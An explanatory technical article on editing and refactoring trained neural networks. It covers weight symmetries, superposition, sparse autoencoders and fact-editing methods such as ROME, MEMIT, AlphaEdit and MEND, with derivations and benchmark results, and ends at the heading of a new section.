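# Editing and refactoring trained neural networks

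## What it means to edit or refactor a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically in many small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, so no person chooses any single value. Editing a trained network means changing selected weights to change a chosen behaviour. Refactoring it means re-expressing it in a different structure while keeping its input-output behaviour exactly or approximately the same. People usually refactor in the hope that the new structure will have simpler or more separable parts, which would make the network easier to understand and perhaps to edit.

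### Weights, activations and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation, and it varies with the input while the weights stay the same.

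Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a series of layers around a shared channel. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector, which each layer updates, is the shared channel, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's vector to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is an ordinary layer of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Both kinds take their input from the stream through a matrix multiplication and add their results back to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.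 A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers with access to a model can read every weight and record every activation, but these numbers still don't explain how the model works.

### What refactoring means in software

The word "refactoring" comes from programming. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines it as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it "easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behavior". Programmers call keeping the behavior unchanged semantics preservation, which means that the same input must give the same output before and after the change. In practice they check this by running the program's tests on both versions.

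The condition's meaning is less obvious for a learned system. In *ReLESS* (2024), Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian pointed out that such systems have no guaranteed right answer to compare against, and that one has to decide whether the condition applies to the source code of the learning algorithm or to the trained model. A change to the trained model would ordinarily count as compiler optimisation, since it does not turn one source text into another. They count it as refactoring anyway, partly because retraining can take days or weeks. They would also accept slightly different outputs if another quality improves, such as speed or robustness, but they leave open how much difference is acceptable. Engineers who refactor networks to make formal verification feasible likewise settle for similar accuracy.

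Editing deliberately changes a trained network's behaviour while keeping its architecture and most of its weights. *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) links the growing interest in editing to cost, since retraining gets more expensive as models grow and editing is a cheap way to modify a model after training. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, published in ICLR Blogposts, distinguishes local edits, which the language-model editing methods ROME and MEMIT aim for, from edits that shift a whole relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals.

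### A network with two neurons

A very small example shows the difference. Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the whole function equals $5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Merging the two neurons into one with outgoing weight 5 is a refactoring because it changes the network's structure but keeps its output the same for every $x$.

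Changing the 3 to a 1 is an edit. The function becomes $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output drops from 5 to 3 at $x = 1$ and from 10 to 6 at $x = 2$. If the editor meant to correct only the output at $x = 1$, the change at $x = 2$ is an off-target effect, a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause.

The merger works because two ReLU neurons in the same layer can be replaced by one whenever their input weights point in the same direction, as Chen and Xu (2024) showed in *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*. If neuron $q$ has input weights $\lambda$ times those of neuron $p$, with $\lambda$ positive, one can delete $q$ and change $p$'s outgoing weight from $a_p$ to $a_p + \lambda a_q$. Here $p$ is the second neuron and $q$ the first, so the new outgoing weight is $3 + 2\cdot 1 = 5$.

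### Exact and approximate refactoring

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines precisely what it means for two networks to behave the same. Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, and locally equivalent on a domain if they give the same output on every input in that domain. Local equivalence is weaker but often sufficient, because real inputs have limits. A pixel's brightness, for example, always lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ stays in that range, the example network is locally equivalent to $5x$, which needs no neurons. They are not equivalent on every input, because at $x = -1$ the original gives 0 and the replacement gives −5.

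For each neuron, Serra and colleagues' algorithm sets up an optimisation problem that can prove whether the neuron is always on or always off over the domain. It can remove any neuron that is always off. An always-on neuron behaves linearly, so if its input weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons in the layer, the algorithm can remove it too and adjust the remaining weights to compensate. They tested the algorithm on networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each (about 90,000 weights), trained with a fairly strong penalty on large weights, it removed about 37 neurons from the first layer and 25 from the second without changing any output. In networks of the same size trained without the penalty, it removed none. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 97.1%.

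Approximate refactoring does not require identical outputs. Chen and Xu merge neurons whose input weights point in similar directions, using a similarity threshold set by the user, and train the network further after a merger. They shrank a classifier of small photographs to 11.5% of its original parameter count, and it kept 94% of its original accuracy. Whether the result is still the same network depends on how much its outputs may differ from the original's and on which inputs one checks.

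### Different weights, same function

Refactoring is possible because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They define a symmetry as a transformation $g$ of the weights $\theta$ that leaves the output unchanged for every input $x$, so that $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$.

The simplest symmetry is reordering the neurons within a layer. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, which is about $10^{158}$ for 100 neurons.

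A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled without changing the network's output, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) therefore counts one free scaling factor per neuron. Rescaling fails for smoothly curved activation functions such as tanh, where the only comparable change is to flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

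Attention layers can be rewritten in more ways than MLP layers without changing what they compute. An attention head decides how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, showed that applying the same rotation $R$ to all the queries and keys leaves the result unchanged, because $R R^\top$ is the identity and drops out of the product. The same is true of the pair of matrices that determine what the head copies. Zhao and colleagues note that any invertible matrix can replace the rotation, provided that its inverse goes on the other side. MLP neurons can't be mixed this way because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before a ReLU gives a different result from mixing them after it.

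The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so rotating it leaves the network's output unchanged as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. (Elhage and colleagues first fold a normalisation step into the neighbouring matrices.) *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's individual coordinates stand out in practice, though this symmetry gives no reason to expect that. The paper tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. The rotated networks are still equivalent, but training produces some of them more often than others.

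This list is incomplete for ReLU networks. Two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, except in the degenerate case where two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. The neurons in the example above do this, so any outgoing weights $u$ and $v$ with $2u + v = 5$ give the same function, including $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Setting the second outgoing weight to 1 changes the original network but leaves this one unchanged, since that weight is already 1. A single weight therefore often has no meaning apart from the weights around it, and the effect of an edit specified as a change to one weight depends on which of the equivalent networks training produced.

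The same freedom can work in the reader's favour. Elhage and colleagues argued that the most efficient way to run a computation and the most readable way to write it down will probably differ, and they rewrote small transformers accordingly. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the whole network becomes a sum:

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

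Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into scores for the next token, $A^h$ records how much head $h$ draws on each earlier token, and $W_{OV}^h$ determines what it copies. The left side of each $\otimes$ acts across tokens, and the right side acts on one token's vector at a time. The first term depends only on the current token and mostly captures which word tends to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term adjusts the prediction based on an earlier token. The refactoring is exact once the model has been simplified in a few ways, but it would be very slow to run. Elhage and colleagues applied it to models of at most two layers, all without MLPs, and said that MLP layers had been much harder to understand.

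### Why the weights are hard to read

MLP layers are difficult to work with partly because neurons are often the wrong unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Some representations also seem to be spread over several heads or layers, so that no single component contains the whole representation.

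The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a unit vector in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present, the dot product of the activations with its own vector is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The layer can therefore represent all three concepts, though neither neuron stands for any one of them. When two concepts appear together, they partly cancel, and each registers at only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time.

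Sparse autoencoders try to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on another network's activations. In a common version it turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer vector $z$ and then back again:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. If training works, each entry of $z$ corresponds to one of the overlapping directions, and a researcher can look at the inputs that activate it and try to name the concept. A transcoder has the same form but learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder is an approximate refactoring,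 while a sparse autoencoder mainly reads activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct a network's activations very accurately. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary had 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40% when it had trained on general text. A bigger and sparser dictionary would reduce the error, but at the extreme it would have one entry per example and explain nothing. Sharkey and colleagues also make the more basic objection that a list of the directions in which activations lie does not describe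 the computation that the weights perform on them.

### Legible is not the same as modular

Papers on editing and refactoring trained networks tend to conflate two goals, legibility and modularity. A network is legible if a person can tell what its parts do. It is modular if it consists of modules, which are parts that each do one job and depend little on the other parts. A circuit, by contrast, is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Circuits can overlap, and someone who understands one completely may still know nothing about the rest of the network.

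*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares circuits to a chapter of a book and modules to a summary. One of its example circuits is the one GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence should be named next. Researchers traced this circuit in detail, but it covers a very narrow set of inputs. A division into modules would describe the whole network roughly and could leave the inside of each module unexplained.

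A network can be modular but still illegible. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in already trained models are highly enmeshed. They then trained small models with an added penalty on interactions between clusters. The resulting circuits were smaller and no longer overlapped, but the penalty only separates the clusters, and someone still has to work out what each one does. A network could also be legible without being modular. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds transformers out of named units that each work like a fuzzy set operation, a test of membership that can be partly true. Each of these units could be readable even if it depended on all the others.

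### Four views

*A framing for interpretability* takes the optimistic view, with little hedging, that networks can be represented as more compressed, modular computational graphs. People who hope this is true, or hope to manage without it, have taken four approaches. Some edit the weights in place without interpreting most of the network. Others want to rewrite the network as a human-readable program. A third group splits the weights into a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter on any one input. A fourth would rather train networks to be interpretable from the start than take apart ones that aren't. Sceptics doubt that ordinary trained networks have clean parts to find.

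## The case for editing weights in place

People build model editors to correct wrong or outdated answers from deployed models, because retraining is too expensive. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, described the alternative they wanted as "issuing patches to adjust model behavior after deployment". Their standard example is the UK's prime minister. Mitchell (2022), in the lecture *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, showed GPT-3 still naming Theresa May in November 2021, more than two years after she had left office.

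Supporters of this work hold that people can correct a model piece by piece without understanding it as a whole, but they differ on how much one has to understand. Mitchell and colleagues treat the model's representations as a black box and train a second network to write the patches. ROME and MEMIT, the two best-known editors, rely on a hypothesis about one kind of layer and leave the rest of the model unexplained. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) admit that nobody has a list of what a layer already stores, but their method needs only a statistical summary. They asked whether such methods might become "a commonplace alternative to traditional opaque fine-tuning approaches" (fine-tuning is further training on new examples).

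### What counts as a good edit

Every edit has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. In Mitchell's lecture, the edit "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Boris Johnson" should also change the answer to "Who is the PM of the UK?" but not the answer to "What club does Messi play for?" Most failures occur near the edge of the scope, on questions such as "Who is the UK deputy PM?" or "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?"

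Mitchell scores an edit by its success (accuracy on questions in scope) and its drawdown (the loss of accuracy on questions out of scope). For example, an edit might be tested on two wordings of the prime minister question and one question about Messi. An edit that fixes only one of the two wordings has a success of 0.5 and a drawdown of 0. An edit that makes the model answer "Boris Johnson" to all three questions has a success of 1 and a drawdown of 1. Plain fine-tuning on a single example tends to fail in both ways.

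Most later papers report success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases of it, and locality, which measures whether other answers stay the same. Many also check fluency, because a damaged model may repeat the new word over and over. The older benchmark, zsRE, tests locality on randomly chosen unrelated facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found this too easy, since an edit is most likely to change answers about similar subjects. They built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. They chose false statements because a model may already assign a true correction a high probability, which makes the edit easy. Each record has two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about similar subjects. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, a neighbourhood prompt might ask where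 the Louvre is.

CounterFact's success measure is lenient in that the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one, even if the model would actually give a different answer. On neighbourhood prompts, the true answer has to stay more probable than the inserted one.

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Editors of this family change MLP layers because of a finding by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out the biases, one can write an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

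$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, $f$ is the activation function, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are neuron $i$'s incoming and outgoing weights. The layer compares $x$ with each key $k_i$ and adds up the values $v_i$, each weighted by how well its key matches $x$.

Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, a value's most favoured word matched the next word of its key's top example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases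 the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a more recent case for reading these layers neuron by neuron.

Meng, Bau and colleagues treat the layer's second matrix, $W$, as a single associative memory instead of reading it neuron by neuron. A key is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters $W$, and its value is the vector that comes out. Any matrix can store a set of these pairs, provided that $Wk \approx v$ for each one. This view doesn't require individual neurons to mean anything, and there is evidence that they often don't.

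### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which layer to edit. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they record every internal vector. In the second they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle". In the third they add the same noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

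They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) could recall. The right word's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. The last token is not always the important one, though. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric".

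From this they concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. To check this, they tried the edit described below at every layer. Paraphrase success peaked around layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified. Researchers dispute whether tracing finds the best layer to edit, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between the layers tracing identifies and those where editing works best. Some users skip tracing, as *CounterMoral* (2026) did when it applied the method to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL using a software library's default layer.

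### The rank-one update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) inserts one fact into one matrix. To make GPT-2 XL output that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact.

For the key $k$, one feeds the model about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations entering $W$ at the last token. For the value $v$, one leaves the weights alone and uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. The new matrix is then

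$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The vector $v - Wk$ is the wanted output minus the current one. The matrix $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already stores, describes which directions ordinary keys use. Not all of these keys are known, so Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace left by this regularity to work out which layer someone has edited.

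The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. Suppose that training left $W$ as the best fit for the stored pairs, so that it minimises $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ and therefore satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The editor wants a matrix $W'$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying $W'k = v$ exactly. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

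$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first condition leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$, so $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$. Substituting this into $W'k = v$ gives $\Lambda = (v - Wk)/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$.

The starting assumption is an idealisation, since nobody trains a language model to minimise $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. But the result doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Among all changes to the layer's weights that send $k$ to $v$, the formula gives the one that causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs on the keys in $K$.

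A two-dimensional case shows what the update does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. The gap is $v - Wk = (-1,1)$, the row vector is $(1,0)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, as intended, and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. But it also sends $(0.6, 0.8)$, which the original matrix left unchanged, to $(0, 1.4)$. For any key $x$, the edit shifts the output by the gap times $k^\top C^{-1}x / k^\top C^{-1}k$. This fraction is 0 for $(0,1)$ and 0.6 for $(0.6,0.8)$, which overlaps with $k$. Off-target effects come from such overlaps, which superposition makes common.

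The matrix $C$ can shift the damage from common keys to rare ones but cannot remove it. Suppose the stored keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, once each, and $(0.6,0.8)$, nine times. The same edit then sends $(0.6,0.8)$ to about $(0.51, 0.89)$, a much smaller change, but it now sends $(0,1)$ to about $(0.64, 0.36)$.

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, inserting each fact into a fresh copy of the model. On GPT-2 XL, which is now old and small, ROME succeeded on nearly all edits and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On neighbourhood prompts, the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did nearly as well on paraphrases (87.9%), but its neighbourhood score fell to 40.4%. Limiting how far each weight could move during fine-tuning raised the neighbourhood score to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase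 score to 48.7%.

The generated text shows the same difference. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still put the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas several other editing methods moved him into medicine or biology too. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

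Meng, Bau and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and didn't recommend it for large-scale use. An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

### Thousands of edits at once

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends ROME to large batches. With thousands of new facts, demanding that every one hold exactly would put too much strain on the old ones, so Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues minimise the total error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and $R$ holds the gap between the wanted and current output for each, the change to the matrix is

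$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $C_0$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. The factor $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, this rule sends $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway to the target, because it counts the old and new pairs equally.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, on the idea that many small changes do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), it edits layers 3 to 8. It first searches for the vector that layer 8 should produce at the end of the subject's name. It then works upwards from layer 3, recomputing the gap between layer 8's output and that vector before each change. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

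With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success and 88.6% on paraphrases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on every measure, though it did better than MEMIT on paraphrases when there were only a few edits. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% success but left a model that could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, against about half an hour for fine-tuning, though its code computed the target vectors one by one and could have done so in parallel. Some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were harder to change than others.

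### Keeping edits away from stored keys

MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by changing the matrix only in directions that the stored keys don't use. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that none of these keys uses. If the columns of $\hat U$ are those eigenvectors, then $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ projects onto the unused directions, and any update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

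$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's output for every key in $K_0$ therefore stays exactly the same. AlphaEdit's full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. Fang and colleagues point out that this takes one extra line of code in a MEMIT-style editor.

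In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only key to protect is $(0.6,0.8)$. The unused direction is then $(0.8,-0.6)$. Without the size penalty, the update still sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and now leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, but it sends $(0,1)$ to $(0.75, 0.25)$. If the editor also had to protect $(0,1)$, no unused direction would remain and no edit would be possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys.

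Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in successive batches, which is harder than making them all at once because each batch after the first starts from an already altered model. The table gives the CounterFact results for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The results in every row but the last are from before 2025.

| Editor and model | Edits | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours (before editing) | Reported by |
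|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1 at a time | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% (78.1%) | Meng, Bau and colleagues |
| ROME, GPT-J (6B) | 1 at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) | Meng, Bau and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J (6B) | 10,000 at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) | Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20B) | 10,000 at once | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% (81.6%) | Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues |
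| MEMIT, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,000 in sequence | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,000 in sequence | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,000 in sequence | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% (89.5%) | Suresh and Hariharan |

The last row comes from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which reran the published code and confirmed the main scores but not the reported consistency of the generated text. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends heavily on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT also succeeded on 98.6% of sequential edits, and AlphaEdit's gain was mostly in locality. Results were less favourable on newer models. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Suresh and Hariharan measured 91.7% success, and the neighbourhood score fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

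The neighbourhood column is the most relevant to the claim that AlphaEdit leaves stored knowledge unchanged. On Llama 3, about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts switched to the wrong answer despite the projection. A likely reason is that many of the neighbours' keys point partly in directions where the keys of the 100,000 sampled facts have little component.

### Learned editors and outside memories

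ROME and its successors depend on a theory of how MLP layers store facts, but Mitchell and colleagues' editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), does not need one. It computes the fine-tuning gradient for the new answer, and a small trained network turns this gradient into a better update.

The difficulty is size. A layer with a $d \times d$ matrix has a gradient with $d^2$ entries, and even a simple linear map from such gradients to rank-one updates would need $2d^3$ parameters, or 2 trillion for $d = 10{,}000$. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, for one token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$. Here $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the error with respect to its output. The editor network takes these $2d$ numbers and returns adjusted versions $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and the edit is

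$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. For one token this is a rank-one change like ROME's, except that training chooses the two vectors instead of a formula. During training, the editor practises on example edits. Its loss falls when the edited model answers a rephrased question correctly, and rises when the edited model's predictions on an unrelated question drift from the original's. Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

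Meng, Bau and colleagues, who developed competing editing methods, found that MEND overgeneralises, changing the model's answers about similar subjects too. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, MEND's edits succeeded 99.1% of the time, and 65.4% of the time on paraphrases, but the model kept its original answer for only 37.9% of similar subjects. Training MEND on CounterFact data raised success on paraphrases to 97.0%, but the model then kept its original answer for only 5.5% of similar subjects. With 10,000 edits at once in GPT-J, MEND had almost no effect.

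Another option is to leave the original weights alone and store the corrections separately. The simplest version is a cache of corrected answers that the system checks before it runs the model. Mitchell points out in a lecture that the system then has to decide when a new question matches a stored one. A cache entry for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should also affect the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", though the two questions have different answers.

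*WISE* (2024) makes this decision inside the network. It copies one MLP layer as a side memory and makes all edits in the copy. For each input, a routing step uses the activations to determine whether an edit applies, and sends the input through either the original layer or the copy. To keep edits from overwriting each other, WISE writes them into random subsets of the copy's weights and later merges the subsets. Since the original layer stays intact, deleting the side memory restores the old model exactly. If the routing step sends an input the wrong way, the input gets either the old answer or an unwanted edit.

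### Editors for long sequences

Facts change one after another, so a practical editing method has to keep working through a long series of updates. The older methods eventually break down. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after only 2,000 edits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, although a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked on the same model.

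Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a sequential rule that gives exactly the same matrix as the batch. They use MEMIT's objective with a weight $\lambda_1$ on the new pairs and $\lambda_2$ on the old ones. Letting $\lambda_1$ grow without limit gives ROME's exact constraint, and letting $\lambda_2$ do so gives AlphaEdit's projection. When a new pair $(k, v)$ arrives, their rule simplifies to

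$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1\,kk^\top$$

where $A_0 = \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top$. This has the form of ROME's update, with $A$ in place of $C$. Because $A$ accumulates the keys of all earlier edits, the editor doesn't have to store the edits themselves. Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit that take them into account. For the new rule it doesn't grow at all. These are worst-case limits, and the match with batch editing holds only in exact arithmetic, since rounding errors can build up over a long series.

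Two editors from 2025, UltraEdit and RLEdit, last much longer than MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, traced this to a step that both share. For each edit, these methods take the layer's input and the gradient at its output, join them into one vector $z$ and rescale it:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

The mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate are calculated over all edits so far and updated with each new one. UltraEdit then computes the weight change directly by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large solutions. RLEdit first passes the rescaled vector through a trained network, much as MEND does.

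Ma and colleagues ran both editors through 20,000 edits on Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion parameters), and performance collapsed when they removed the rescaling. Surprisingly, the second 10,000 edits worked better after the first 10,000 than without them. They attribute this to early edits improving the estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$, which keeps later updates small and nearly at right angles to one another. Their proof assumes that the gradients' statistics drift less and less as editing continues, and the running estimates did settle in this way. Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore makes some warm-up edits before the real ones. It also removes correlations between the gradient's coordinates.

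## The case for rewriting a network as a readable program

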